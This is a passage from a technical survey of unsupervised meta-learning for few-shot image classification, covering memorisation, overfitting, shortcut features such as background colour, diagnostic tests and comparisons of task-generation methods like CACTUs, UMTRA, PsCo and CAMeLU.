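A meta-learner that has learned an irrelevant feature does well on tasks made from new clusters but badly on tasks with human labels. An overfitted meta-learner does badly on both. Telling them apart requires measuring accuracy on held-out tasks of both kinds. A few hundred labelled images are enough for the human-labelled tasks. Checks that don't use labels can reveal poorly separated clusters, but not whether well-separated clusters are based on an irrelevant feature.

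### Ignoring the support set

Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, described networks that solve their training tasks without using the support set. In one example, a system has to report how far an object has turned from its reference position, which differs from object to object. The support set reveals that position. But with only 50 training objects, a network can recognise each one and recall its reference position, which is no help with a new object. Memorisation is complete when

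I(ŷ; S | x, θ) = 0

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing the support set S helps determine the prediction ŷ when the query image x and the trained weights θ are already known. If it is zero, changing the support set does not change the prediction.

To produce this failure in image classification, Yin and colleagues gave each class the same numeric label in every task. They then measured MAML's accuracy on the training tasks before it had adapted to their support sets.

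| 1-shot tasks with fixed class numbers | Training tasks, before adaptation | New tasks, after adaptation | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20-way, MAML | 99.2% | 7.8% | 5% |
| Omniglot, 20-way, MAML with their penalty | 5.0% | 83.3% | 5% |
| miniImageNet, 5-way, MAML | 99.4% | 26.3% | 20% |
| miniImageNet, 5-way, MAML with their penalty | 20.0% | 43.6% | 20% |

The penalty limits how much information the network can store in the weights that the inner loop does not update, so the network has to get that information from the support set.

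Hsu and colleagues' random numbering also prevents this kind of memorisation, because a network that ignores the support set then scores 1/N. If the ACAI run used random numbering, the network must have relied on the support set to reach high accuracy.

### Adapting only to familiar tasks

*Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (Rajendran, Irpan and Jang, 2020) distinguishes memorisation from learner overfitting, in which the network uses the support set well on training tasks but not on new ones. *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction, based on whether the support set contributes to adaptation.

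Memorisation and learner overfitting can be hard to tell apart from the final scores. Rajendran and colleagues trained MAML on miniImageNet with fixed groups of five classes, always numbered in the same order. Every run overfitted, but the type of overfitting depended on the random seed. In one run, training accuracy was already high before adaptation, which indicates memorisation. In another run with the same settings, it became high only after adaptation, which indicates learner overfitting.

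Accuracy on new tasks was 30.2%. Shuffling the numbers within each group raised it to 42.7%, and forming new groups as well raised it to 46.0%. For prototypical networks, shuffling made no difference, since the distance to a prototype does not depend on its number, but new groups raised accuracy from 32.5% to 37.2%.

A larger supply of tasks may also help. Miranda and colleagues trained MAML on 200 artificial regression tasks and found that the loss on held-out tasks rose while the training loss fell. With an unlimited supply of tasks, both losses fell. However, the unlimited tasks were sine curves, while the 200 tasks came from random neural networks, so the kind of task differed as well as the number.

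None of these remedies deals with an irrelevant feature. Rajendran and colleagues warn that making more tasks from the same data can reduce a mismatch between training and test tasks but may not remove it. If the clusters follow background colour, every new combination of them is still a task of telling background colours apart.

### Working by elimination

A network can also raise its score by comparing the query images with one another. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts the batch average from each activation and divides by the batch standard deviation. In MAML the batch is the query set, so the prediction for one image depends on the others. Hsu and colleagues noticed that with one query image per class, the network could exploit this dependence through something like a process of elimination. The resulting improvement was large but spurious, so they used five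 query images per class.

A two-class example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the network gives each image a score, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 around +1 for class 1 and −1 for class 2. Classifying each image by the sign of its own score gives 84% accuracy. With one image from each class, subtracting their average score makes one score positive and the other negative, so both images are classified correctly whenever the class 1 image has the higher score, which happens 92% of the time. With five images per class, subtracting the average gives only 85% accuracy.

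*TaskNorm* (Bronskill, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) shows that methods of this kind can lose their advantage and fail when images arrive one at a time or in different class proportions from those in training. *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning* (2022) notes that a real query set could be highly imbalanced.

Elimination can also raise downstream accuracy if the downstream tasks have one query image per class. A tester can detect this by keeping the number of query images the same but drawing the class of each at random. Testing images one at a time also prevents elimination, but it changes the averages that batch normalisation relies on, which may itself lower accuracy. Bronskill and colleagues found that MAML scored no better than chance when it normalised new tasks with averages stored during training.

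### Three tests

Three further tests separate an irrelevant feature from the two kinds of overfitting.

1. **Scramble the support labels.** Give every class in the support set the number of another class, and leave the query labels unchanged. A network that ignores the support set keeps its score. A network that uses it now gives wrong answers, and in a 5-way task its accuracy falls from 95% to about 1%. Prototypical networks always depend on the support set, so this test is mainly useful for methods like MAML.
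2. **Use held-out generated tasks.** Set some images aside before clustering, then cluster them separately with the same embedding network and make tasks from the result. New combinations of the old clusters are not enough, because a network that had memorised each image's cluster would do well on them. New images from the old clusters are not enough either, since Yin and colleagues point out that a memorising network can generalise to new data from its training tasks.
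3. **Use labelled downstream tasks.** Compare the score with chance and with training from scratch.

| What the network has learned | Training tasks with scrambled support labels | Held-out generated tasks | Downstream tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| To ignore the support set | High | Near chance | Near chance |
| To adapt only to familiar clusters | Near zero | Low | Low |
| An irrelevant feature | Near zero | High | Near chance |
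| A useful feature | Near zero | High | Better than training from scratch |

In the two-feature model, a network that ignores shape fits the third row, with 0% on colour tasks when the support labels are scrambled.

The tests also measure the two parts of the gap between training loss and downstream loss. The drop from training tasks to held-out generated tasks estimates the sampling error, and the further drop to downstream tasks estimates the mismatch. Hsu and colleagues' validation tasks had human labels, so the drop from training to validation combines sampling error and mismatch. They saw no substantial overfitting to the generated tasks in their main experiments, and credit this to the huge number of possible tasks.

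### Could the ACAI network have memorised its clusters?

The ACAI run's high accuracy on its training tasks could still come from memorisation. Even with shuffled cluster numbers, the network could have memorised which training images belong together and used the support set to find each cluster's current number. Cluster matching works in much the same way.

A rough calculation suggests this is unlikely. With 500 clusters, as in their other runs, recording one image's cluster takes about nine bits, so the 38,400 training images of miniImageNet would need about 344,000 bits. MAML's network for miniImageNet has about 33,000 weights, so each would have to store ten bits. For CelebA's 162,770 training images, each weight would have to store 48 bits, more than the 32 bits a weight usually occupies. The prototypical network is larger and would need about 3 bits per weight for miniImageNet and 13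 for CelebA.

A rougher record of the clusters would take less space and could still give high accuracy, so the calculation does not rule out memorisation. The network also mastered the tasks quickly, which fits learning a simple pattern such as background colour better than memorising tens of thousands of separate facts. Testing the network on held-out generated tasks would show whether it had memorised the clusters or learned such a pattern, and would require no human labels.

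### Signals that need no downstream labels

Users without labels can still check whether the clusters are consistent. One check is stability: run k-means again from a different random start, or on half of the images, and see whether the same images end up together. A common measure of agreement between two partitions U and V is normalised mutual information,

NMI(U, V) = I(U; V) / √( H(U) H(V) )

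where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the images are spread over the clusters. The score is 1 for identical partitions and 0 for unrelated ones. Hsu and colleagues used it as a stopping rule in an experiment on ImageNet, training DeepCluster until the agreement between successive rounds of clustering settled.

The twelve photographs of cats and dogs show the weakness of this measure. The partition by brightness and direction has an NMI of 0.54 with the partition by brightness alone, but each has an NMI of only 0.06 with the division into cats and dogs. The two partitions agree because both use brightness, which barely separates cats from dogs.

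Another signal is the effective rank of the embeddings, which estimates how many directions they use. One version computes the entropy of the directions' shares of the variance and raises e to that power. For the pixels in the earlier example of a small object on a large background, the result is 1.3 out of a possible 201, a clear warning that one property dominates. But whitening removes this warning because it gives every direction an equal share. An embedding that described backgrounds in 50 independent ways could also have an effective rank of 50 without containing any information about objects.

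In *Labeled-Data-Free Meta-Learning*, Sun, Tanaka and Iwata give each generated task a weight based on confidence and balance. For each unlabelled image xₙ, an already trained classifier t outputs a list of class probabilities Mₜ(xₙ), and the weight of the resulting task is

wₜ = exp( −α (1/N) Σₙ H(Mₜ(xₙ)) + β H( (1/N) Σₙ Mₜ(xₙ) ) )

Here N is the number of images. The first term lowers the weight when the classifier is unsure about individual images, and the second raises it when the images are spread evenly over the classes. The weight multiplies the task's loss in the outer loop. Sun, Tanaka and Iwata set both α and β to 0.5.

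On 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet tasks, accuracy was 33.6% with the weights and 31.0% without them. The standard errors over five runs were 1.2 and 2.9 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that the weights track label quality is better. Across 200 tasks, the weight correlated at −0.56 with the cross-entropy between the generated labels and the true ones, so tasks with higher weights tended to have more accurate labels.

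This link may not hold for clusters. The classifiers had learned human-defined classes, so their confidence reflected how well an image fitted one of those classes. A cluster can be just as clear-cut when it follows background colour. The formula gives these weights to tasks with five classes:

| Labels in the task | Weight |
|---|---|
| Every image certain, classes of equal size | 2.24 |
| Every image 80% certain, classes of equal size | 1.52 |
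| Every image certain, all in one class | 1.00 |
| Every image equally likely to be in any class | 1.00 |

A task made from crisp, evenly sized colour clusters gets the highest possible weight, and would count about one and a half times as much as a task with object labels that are 80% certain. Ordinary k-means tasks would all get the same weight, because each image belongs fully to one cluster and each class has the same number of images. Their weights could differ only if the clustering method gave probabilities.

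Crisp colour clusters would also be stable, agree across partitions and lead to high accuracy on held-out generated tasks. Better statistics alone cannot solve this problem. Suppose one person wants to sort animal photographs by habitat and another wants to sort them by species. Any score computed only from the images and clusters is the same for both people, even if the clusters are ideal for one and useless for the other. A useful check therefore needs some information about what the downstream tasks are meant to ignore.

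### Recolouring the images

Even without labelling any images, a user can often say that a property should not matter. If the suspected property is background colour, the check has four steps.

1. Change the colours of a sample of images, ideally only in the background.
2. Compute the new embeddings with the same network, and assign each one to the nearest existing cluster centre.
3. Count how many images have changed cluster.
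4. Repeat with a trivial change, such as a slight crop, to see how many images change cluster anyway.

If recolouring moves far more images than the trivial change does, the clusters depend on colour. In the example with cats and dogs, swapping dark and bright backgrounds moves all twelve photographs to a different cluster in the first partition. Mirroring the photographs, which reverses the direction the animal faces, also moves all twelve. Clusters based on whether the animal is a cat or a dog would not change in either case.

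The same idea works on a trained meta-learner. The tester recolours the query images of a generated task but leaves the support images unchanged. In the two-feature model, reversing the colour of every query image lowers the accuracy of a network that ignores shape from 100% to 0% on colour tasks.

The check depends on choosing the right property to change. Colour helps show whether a fruit is ripe, for example, so sensitivity to it is not always a fault. Recolouring also won't reveal clusters based on a camera artefact that nobody suspected. And artificial changes can produce images unlike any the embedding network was trained on, so an image may change cluster just because it looks unusual.

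### The cost of a small labelled check

Labelled downstream tasks test for every irrelevant property at once, and the check needs surprisingly few of them. For MAML trained on DeepCluster clusters, Hsu and colleagues give the 39.90% accuracy on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet tasks a 95% interval of ±0.74 points over 1,000 tasks. The standard deviation between tasks is therefore about

0.74 × √1000 / 1.96 ≈ 12 points

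With ten independent tasks, the standard error of the average is 12/√10, or about 4 points. Each task has five support images and 25 query images, so ten tasks take 300 labelled images.

A system with a true score of 40% would then be about five standard errors above the chance level of 20%. Its 12-point lead over training from scratch is harder to establish because both scores are uncertain. The standard error of the difference is about 4.8 points if each system is tested on a separate set of ten tasks.

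Testing both systems on the same tasks reduces this error, because a task that is hard for one system is often hard for the other. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends such paired tests and reports a correlation of 0.675 between the scores of two methods on traffic signs. With the same correlation here, the standard error of the difference would fall to about 2.8 points.

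It takes more data to distinguish a useless system from training from scratch, because their scores on these tasks differ by only 7.6 points. Testing each system on about 21 independent tasks (630 labelled images) would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Users rarely need to make this distinction, though, because neither result would justify using the system.

The check is most useful soon after accuracy on the generated tasks levels off. In the two-feature model, training has almost stopped by then, so continuing for the full 60,000 updates probably wouldn't help.

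A person can check the clusters even earlier, before meta-training, by looking at pairs of images from the same cluster and counting how many show the same kind of object. Two random training images from miniImageNet match only 1.6% of the time, so 50 random pairs should contain about one match. Ten matches in 50 same-cluster pairs would be a good sign. Few matches would be concerning but wouldn't prove failure, since clusters can have a useful theme that differs from the human classes.

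### Tasks that share classes or images

The standard error of 4 points assumes independent tasks, which a small labelled dataset may not provide. The test set of miniImageNet has 20 classes, enough for only four 5-way tasks with no class in common. If ten tasks share classes, an unusually easy class raises several scores at once. For n tasks with a standard deviation of s and a correlation of ρ between any two scores, the standard error of the average is

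s √( (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n )

With s = 12 and a correlation of 0.1 between tasks, the average over ten tasks has a standard error of 5.2 points, about what five independent tasks would give. Adding more tasks cannot bring the standard error below about 3.8 points.

Reusing images has a similar effect. Lafargue and colleagues tested few-shot methods on a texture dataset with 840 test images, using tasks of 100 images each. The 95% interval for one method was ±0.52 points with 600 tasks that could reuse images, but ±4.50 points when no image could appear twice, which limited the test to at most eight tasks.

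The narrow interval shows how much the average would vary with other tasks made from the same 840 images. The wide one also covers the choice of images, so it is the one to use for predicting performance on new photographs. The interval of ±0.74 points is also of the narrow kind, because Hsu and colleagues drew their 1,000 tasks from 20 classes and 12,000 images. For a small check, labeling a few images from many classes is therefore better than building many tasks from a few classes.

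## Which ways of building tasks transfer better?

Tasks transfer better when the people who build them add information about which differences between images should not matter. K-means uses no such information, so whatever dominates the embedding also dominates the tasks. Later methods add it, for example by filtering out colour before clustering or by choosing changes to the images that leave an object's identity intact. One of the most accurate methods also starts from features that a network learned from human labels.

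### Removing colour before clustering

DeepCluster, which trains a network to predict its own clusters, helped MAML most on miniImageNet, but it too has to be kept from relying on colour. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018), which introduced the method, shows that when a network is trained this way on ordinary colour photographs, most of its first-layer filters capture only colour.

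*Unsupervised Pre-Training of Image Features on Non-Curated Data* (2019) explains why a similar method favours colour. Grouping images by colour gives balanced clusters that a convolutional network can easily predict, so it is a good solution to the training objective. Both works address this by giving the network the output of a Sobel filter instead of the colours.

At each pixel, the filter estimates how fast brightness changes from left to right and from top to bottom. For the left-to-right value, it adds the three neighbours on each side, counting the middle one twice, and subtracts the left total from the right. An even background gives zero whether it is dark or bright. At the left edge of an object with brightness 0.5, a background of 0.9 gives 4 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −1.6 and a background of 0.2 gives +1.2. The filter therefore removes most of the variation in background brightness, but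 the background still affects the object's outline, and pose and background texture remain.

The filter greatly improved downstream results in *Unsupervised Pre-Training of Image Features on Non-Curated Data*. *Invariant Information Clustering for Unsupervised Image Classification and Segmentation* (2018) also reports a benefit, and says the filter discourages clusters based on colour and favours those based on shape.

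However, the best treatment of colour depends on the rest of the method. In *Deep Image Clustering with Category-Style Representation* (2020), clustering CIFAR-10 worked best with greyscale images without the Sobel filter and worst with colour images. In *Multi-Modal Deep Clustering* (2019), the filter lowered performance once the network also had to recognise each image's rotation. The suggested reason is that the rotation task directs the network to the object, and colour then helps to tell objects apart.

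Hsu and colleagues built on DeepCluster's published code but do not say whether they kept the filter, so its contribution to their results is unknown.

### Tasks from altered copies of one image

Khodadadeh, Bölöni and Shah (2018), in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Image Classification*, do without clusters. Their method, UMTRA, makes an N-way task as follows:

1. Draw N unlabelled images at random and treat each as its own class. These images are the support set.
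2. Alter each image, for example by shifting it or changing its colours.
3. Use the altered copies as the query set, each with the label of its original.

This only works if the N images usually show different kinds of object. For 5-way tasks, the probability that all five images differ in kind is 99.21% with 1,200 Omniglot characters but 85.23% with miniImageNet's 64 training classes, so about one miniImageNet task in seven puts two images of the same kind into different classes.

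The alterations also have to leave the true class unchanged. Khodadadeh and colleagues choose them from what they know about the images, since nobody can check this condition without labels. The choice makes a large difference on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet tasks:

| Alteration | Downstream accuracy |
|---|---|
| No practice (training from scratch) | 24.17% |
| None (identical copies) | 26.49% |
| Shifts and flips | 30.16% |
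| Shifts, flips and random conversion to greyscale | 32.80% |
| Shifts, flips, rotations and colour distortions | 35.09% |
| AutoAugment | 39.93% |

Greyscale conversion alone added 2.6 points. The next row changes both rotation and colour, so it does not isolate the effect of colour.

AutoAugment is a set of alterations that other researchers had optimised using labelled images. *Assume, Augment and Learn* (2019), which presents a related method, objects that using it "in a way, defeats the purpose of unsupervised learning". Without AutoAugment, UMTRA's best score on these tasks is almost five points below that of MAML trained on DeepCluster clusters. On Omniglot, just blanking out random pixels and shifting the characters gave 83.80%, 15 points more than ACAI clusters.

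### How random colour changes remove colour

The two-feature model, in which a and b are the weights on colour and shape, shows why colour changes help. In a 2-way task made from copies, the query is a copy of support image 1. It keeps the shape s₁ but has a colour c′, which may be new. The logit margin is

m = a²[(c′ − c₂)² − (c′ − c₁)²] + b²(s₁ − s₂)²

If the copy keeps its colour, the expression in square brackets is 4 when the two support images differ in colour and 0 otherwise, so colour can only help. If the program redraws the colour at random, the expression is as likely to be −4 as +4. It then averages zero, so any weight on colour raises the expected loss. With b = 1, the expected losses are:

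| Query images | Colour used (a = 1) | Colour ignored (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies with their original colour | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Copies with a random colour | 0.77 | 0.36 |

Random recolouring thus drives out colour by the same mechanism that drives out shape when the tasks come from colour clusters.

The harm is also the same, with the features reversed. A network with a = 0 scores at chance (50%) on 2-way colour tasks. The colour clusters would have been better for sorting ripe fruit from unripe. Recolouring only some of the copies is a compromise, because the query's colour still matches its original more often than not, so the network keeps some weight on colour.

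*Multi-Modal Deep Clustering* reports a drop in performance after Sobel filtering, which suggests that losing colour hurts performance on real photographs too. However, that experiment filtered every image and did not use random colour changes. A direct test would compare networks trained with and without recolouring on downstream tasks that people defined by colour.

### Matches that improve during training

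Two photographs of different dogs usually differ more than two altered copies of one photograph. PsCo, a method from Jang, Lee and Shin (2023), in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning via Few-shot Pseudo-supervised Contrastive Learning*, therefore searches for different images that may belong together. It builds each task during training:

1. Take N new images, for example 256, and treat each as the query image of its own class.
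2. Compute their embeddings zᵢ with a slow-moving copy of the network. The copy's weights φ follow the trained weights θ by the rule φ ← rφ + (1 − r)θ, where r is a number between 0 and 1.
3. For each query image, pick the K most similar embeddings z̃ⱼ from a store of earlier images. These are its support set.

No stored image should serve two classes, so the program looks for assignments Aᵢⱼ, each 0 or 1, that maximise

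Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ zᵢ·z̃ⱼ, with Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ = K and Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ ≤ 1

An exact solution at every step would be too slow, and a fast approximation takes its place. The trained network then embeds another altered copy of each query image, qᵢ, and minimises

−(1/N) Σᵢ (1/K) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ log [ exp(qᵢ·z̃ⱼ/τ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·z̃ₗ/τ) ]

Here l runs over the whole support set, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar images. The loss falls as each query image gets closer to its own support images relative to the others. PsCo adds a second loss that matches altered copies of the same image.

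CACTUs fixes its clusters before meta-learning, so it can't correct bad ones. PsCo's matches change as the network trains, and Jang and colleagues found that query and support images shared a true class more often as training went on. But if the early embedding groups images by background, the matches will share backgrounds and training on them could strengthen that grouping, although the alterations work against this.

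Jang and colleagues tested where colour changes help, while keeping shifts and other geometric changes throughout. The figures are for miniImageNet.

| Images with random colour changes | 5-way 1-shot | 5-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.68% | 55.05% |
| Only those used for finding matches | 43.56% | 58.77% |
| Both kinds | 44.54% | 60.04% |
| Only those the network learns to classify | 46.70% | 63.26% |

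Colour changes added six to eight points in the best arrangement, which leaves the matching images in their true colours. Colour is therefore useful evidence that two photographs show the same kind of object, but it is a harmful shortcut when the network can use it to solve the task.

PsCo's 46.70% nearly matches the 46.81% of MAML with human labels, but PsCo's network had five convolutional blocks and MAML's had four. PsCo also transferred well to other datasets. After training on miniImageNet, it scored 88% on 5-way 5-shot tasks using crop disease photographs, while MAML trained with human labels scored 77%.

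### Mixed query images and a trained feature extractor

Vettoruzzo, Vanschoren and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning via In-Context Learning*, make the copies harder to recognise. Their method, CAMeLU, takes an altered copy x̃ of a support image and blends it with an unrelated image z:

x = λz + (1 − λ)x̃

The share λ is random but always below one half. The blend keeps the label of x̃, which adds the assumption that an object keeps its class when other content overlaps it. A transformer then predicts each query image's label by in-context learning from the embeddings and labels of the support images.

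Blending helps only in some cases. Compared with ordinary alterations, it raised 5-way 1-shot accuracy on CUB, a collection of bird species, from 62.19% to 65.52%, but lowered it on miniImageNet from 78.20% to 76.51% and on CIFAR-FS from 64.30% to 61.79%. When MAML replaced the transformer, training on the blended tasks gave 34.04% on miniImageNet, compared with 39.93% for UMTRA.

CAMeLU's 76.51% also can't be compared directly with PsCo's 46.70%, because CAMeLU's embeddings come from a much larger network, a ResNet-50 already trained on human labels to classify 964 ImageNet classes. Vettoruzzo and colleagues excluded miniImageNet's validation and test classes from this training, and CAMeLU leaves the network unchanged. They acknowledge as a limitation that the pipeline is not fully unsupervised.

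They also tried other ResNet-50 extractors, including two trained without labels, SimCLR and SwAV. SimCLR trains a network to match altered copies of an image, and SwAV trains it to assign such copies to the same cluster. All three extractors in the table were trained on the full ImageNet collection, which includes the miniImageNet test classes, so the miniImageNet scores are probably too high.

| How the extractor learned | miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | CUB, 5-way 1-shot |
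|---|---|---|
| With human labels | 78.17% | 60.69% |
| SwAV | 60.16% | 44.39% |
| SimCLR | 56.10% | 36.85% |

Going without labels lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points, but making the practice tasks from miniImageNet instead of the much larger ImageNet lowered it only from 76.51% to 75.99%. Much of the information CAMeLU uses about which differences matter therefore seems to come from human labels, through the extractor.

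### Tolerance of wrong labels

No automatic method reproduces human classes exactly, so the meta-learner also has to cope with wrong labels. Guan and colleagues compared MAML with ordinary training, in which a single classifier learns all the classes at once. With correct labels, the two scored about the same. With 30% of the labels corrupted, MAML scored 80.72% on 5-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks and 37.51% on miniImageNet, while ordinary training scored 64.65% and 29.68%.

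They also tracked how much each layer's activations changed from one epoch to the next. In MAML, wrong labels mainly disturbed the head and left the other layers stable, but in ordinary training they disturbed every layer.

Their theory treats labelling as the removal of uncertainty. If annotation removes an amount of entropy H from m images in C equally common classes, the expected number of correct labels is

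m′ = (m/C) e^(H/m)

This rises from m/C with no annotation, which is what guessing would give, to m with full annotation. Guan and colleagues insert this number into existing bounds on the gap between training error and error on new data. The main terms are

- ordinary training: M √( C₁ ln(1/δ) / (2m e^(H/m)) )
- meta-learning: M √( C₂² k ln(1/δ) / (2m e^(H/m)) )

where M is the largest possible loss and the bounds hold with probability 1 − δ. C₁ is the number of classes in the dataset, C₂ the number in each task, and k the number of images per class in a task. The bound for meta-learning is smaller when

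C₂² k < C₁

For five-way tasks with two images per class, the left side is 50, far below the roughly 1,600 characters in Omniglot. With six images per class, as in MAML's training tasks in CACTUs, the left side is 150, which exceeds miniImageNet's 64 training classes. A smaller upper bound also does not guarantee a smaller error.

The meta-learning bound assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, so it limits the sampling error but not the mismatch between generated and downstream tasks.

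Tolerance of random label errors does not protect against colour clusters. Suppose the labels follow shape, except that a random 30% are flipped. Among 1,000 images with two equally common shapes, the labels that agree with shape outnumber those that disagree by 400 on average, with a standard deviation of about 29. More images make the pattern clearer because the errors partly cancel. If the labels instead follow colour, and colour is independent of shape, the expected difference is zero however many images there are.

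Judged by shape, the colour labels are wrong half the time, as often as labels assigned by coin flip. But a network can learn to predict the colour labels perfectly and can't do so for the coin flips, so a user can't tell from the error rate alone whether the network will learn little or learn the wrong thing.

### Adaptive clusters

Guan and colleagues used these results to design MINO, which trains MAML on clusters from DBSCAN instead of k-means. DBSCAN starts a cluster wherever enough points lie within a set distance of one another, and extends it through neighbouring dense regions. The number of clusters, and so the number of classes in a task, adapts to the data. MINO also reduces the influence of tasks for which the network's representation is unstable, since instability often accompanies wrong labels.

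Neither change adds information about which features matter. Images with similar backgrounds can form dense clusters and have stable representations in the network. MINO could then give tasks built from these clusters a high weight, as weighting tasks by confidence would.

The table compares the methods on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet tasks. The earlier results come from the papers that introduced the methods, except for the MAML result with human labels, which comes from Hsu and colleagues.

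| Method | Information added about the images | Earlier result | Guan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUs with MAML and DeepCluster | A learned embedding | 39.90% | 39.11% |
| UMTRA | Alterations that should preserve the class | 39.93% | 39.14% |
| PsCo | Alterations, and matches between different images | 46.70% | 42.90% |
| MINO | A learned embedding, and how dense its clusters must be | None | 44.73% |
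| MAML with human labels | The classes themselves | 46.81% | 46.81% |

In Guan and colleagues' comparison, MINO beats PsCo by 1.8 points, but MINO's score is 2.0 points below the one Jang and colleagues report for PsCo. It is therefore unclear from these figures which method is better.

It is also unclear which parts of MINO help on few-shot tasks. In the experiment that removes one component at a time, the Omniglot scores listed for the full method are identical to the main table's scores for a different method, Meta-GMVAE. A separate test without labelled examples gives some support to adaptive clustering, since DBSCAN beat k-means by 1.2 to 4.1 points on each of six datasets.

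### Does meta-learning improve on a good embedding?

A simpler way to use an embedding is to skip the practice tasks and fit a linear classifier to the embedded support images. This did much worse than meta-learning in Hsu and colleagues' main experiments. With DeepCluster embeddings of miniImageNet, the linear classifier scored 39.79% on 5-way 5-shot tasks, while MAML trained on clusters of the same embeddings scored 53.97%.

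The order reversed when they trained both DeepCluster and MAML on over a million ImageNet photographs, again leaving out the classes used for validation and testing. The table gives accuracy on 5-way miniImageNet tasks.

| Labelled examples per class | 5 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on DeepCluster embeddings | 79.05% | 87.41% | 90.10% |
| MAML trained on DeepCluster clusters | 76.42% | 82.85% | 85.25% |
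| MAML trained on human labels | 86.23% | 91.14% | 92.06% |

MAML trained on clusters was slightly ahead only with one example per class. This training had added 14 points at the smaller scale, but at the larger scale its result was 2.6 points below the simpler method's.

Part of this difference may come from how the methods were compared. Hsu and colleagues tuned the linear classifier on labelled validation data and rescaled its embeddings using statistics from the whole test set, which they call unfair. MAML may also have scaled poorly with the number of examples, since even with human labels it led the linear classifier by only two points at 50 examples per class.

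CAMeLU's results support the same conclusion. Vettoruzzo and colleagues fitted a classification layer to SimCLR and SwAV features for each task, and separately trained CAMeLU with the same two kinds of extractor. The classification layer was more accurate on all five datasets, with either one or five examples per class. With SimCLR features and one example per class, it scored 83.32% on miniImageNet and 47.35% on CUB, compared with CAMeLU's 56.10% and 36.85%. CAMeLU looks competitive with self-supervised learning only when its extractor was trained with labels.

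The strongest evidence for generated tasks comes from PsCo. Jang and colleagues added it to two self-supervised methods, MoCo v2 and BYOL, using ResNet-50 networks and ImageNet photographs. They then tested 5-way 5-shot accuracy on eight other datasets, including cars and satellite images. PsCo raised average accuracy by 5.7 points over MoCo v2 and 9.4 points over BYOL. Accuracy fell only on chest X-rays with MoCo v2, from 24.28% to 23.60%.

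The difference may arise because PsCo uses its tasks to improve the embedding. CACTUs trains a separate network on the clusters, and CAMeLU leaves its extractor unchanged, so neither can improve the embedding it starts from.

SimCLR, SwAV, MoCo v2 and BYOL all date from 2020, and newer models such as DINOv3 and Pixio would be a harder test. Pixio's embeddings place photographs of the same ImageNet class close together, so a nearest-prototype rule might work well on them without any practice tasks. Comparing PsCo run on top of such a model with a linear classifier on the unchanged features would show how much generated tasks still add.

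## Do generated tasks transfer outside image clustering?

Generated tasks can transfer even when they don't look like the downstream tasks. Neural networks have learned to classify pictures of clothing by training on digits scrambled into noise, and language models have improved at mathematics by training on programming puzzles they wrote. In the cases that transfer, the generated tasks require a skill that the downstream tasks also require, such as finding a pattern in labelled examples.

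### Scrambled digits

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made practice tasks from the handwritten digits of MNIST. For each task they drew a random matrix A and a random reordering ρ of the ten labels, and replaced every labelled image (x, y) with

(Ax, ρ(y))

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and each entry of the matrix A is normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1/784. Each pixel of the transformed image mixes all the original pixels, so the image looks like noise to a person. But the same matrix applies to every image in a task, and all images of the same digit share a label, so the labels follow a pattern that a model can learn, unlike the random labels that Maennel and colleagues studied.

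A transformer receives the labelled images of a task one after another and predicts each label before it receives the answer. Training minimises

Σⱼ L( f(x₁, y₁, …, xⱼ₋₁, yⱼ₋₁, xⱼ; θ), yⱼ )

averaged over tasks. The earlier images act as the support set and image j as the query. At test time all learning happens in context.

To find out what the transformer had learned, Kirsch and colleagues measured how much its accuracy rose from the first prediction in a sequence to the last. As they increased the number of training tasks, its behaviour passed through three phases.

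| Phase | On training tasks | On new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising tasks | Accurate from the first image, so examples add nothing | No improvement with examples |
| Identifying tasks | Improves as examples reveal which task it is | No improvement with examples |
| General learning | Improves with examples | Improves with examples, even on a different dataset |

General learning required at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network. The middle phase resembles the behaviour of Li and colleagues' transformers, which could specialise in the 20 regression tasks they were trained on.

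The next table shows accuracy on the hundredth image of a task, after 99 labelled examples. Chance accuracy is 10%. MAML and the transformer trained only on scrambled MNIST. Fashion MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.70% | 62.24% | 19.40% | 14.58% |
| Gradient descent, one example at a time | 70.31% | 50.78% | 14.84% | 10.16% |
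| MAML | 53.71% | 48.44% | 17.38% | 11.33% |

The transformer beat gradient descent by 11 points on clothing images, although it was trained only on digits. MAML did slightly worse than gradient descent on the same images. Kirsch and colleagues suggest that MAML relies on reusing features, which is less useful when the tasks vary this much. The transformer's figures come from 768 predictions per dataset, so its two-point lead over MAML on CIFAR-10 is within sampling error.

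Accuracy on photographs was low because this learning procedure contains no information about what photographs show, and scrambling also destroys the information about which pixels are neighbours. Kirsch and colleagues then added information about photographs by passing the images through a network trained on ImageNet and scrambling its features instead of the pixels. The transformer learned a way of learning from MNIST tasks in this form, and then reached about 45% on CIFAR-10 with 100 examples.

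### Why scrambled digits transfer and colour clusters do not

In tasks made from colour clusters, colour always separates the classes. A network can encode colour in its weights and use the support set only to match colours to labels. Scrambling moves the relevant pattern to a different place in the input for each task. With thousands of scramblings, there are too many patterns to store, so the network has to find the right one from the support set.

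The distances between images stay roughly the same. If two images differ by d, each of the 784 entries of Ad has variance ‖d‖²/784, so

E‖Ad‖² = ‖d‖²

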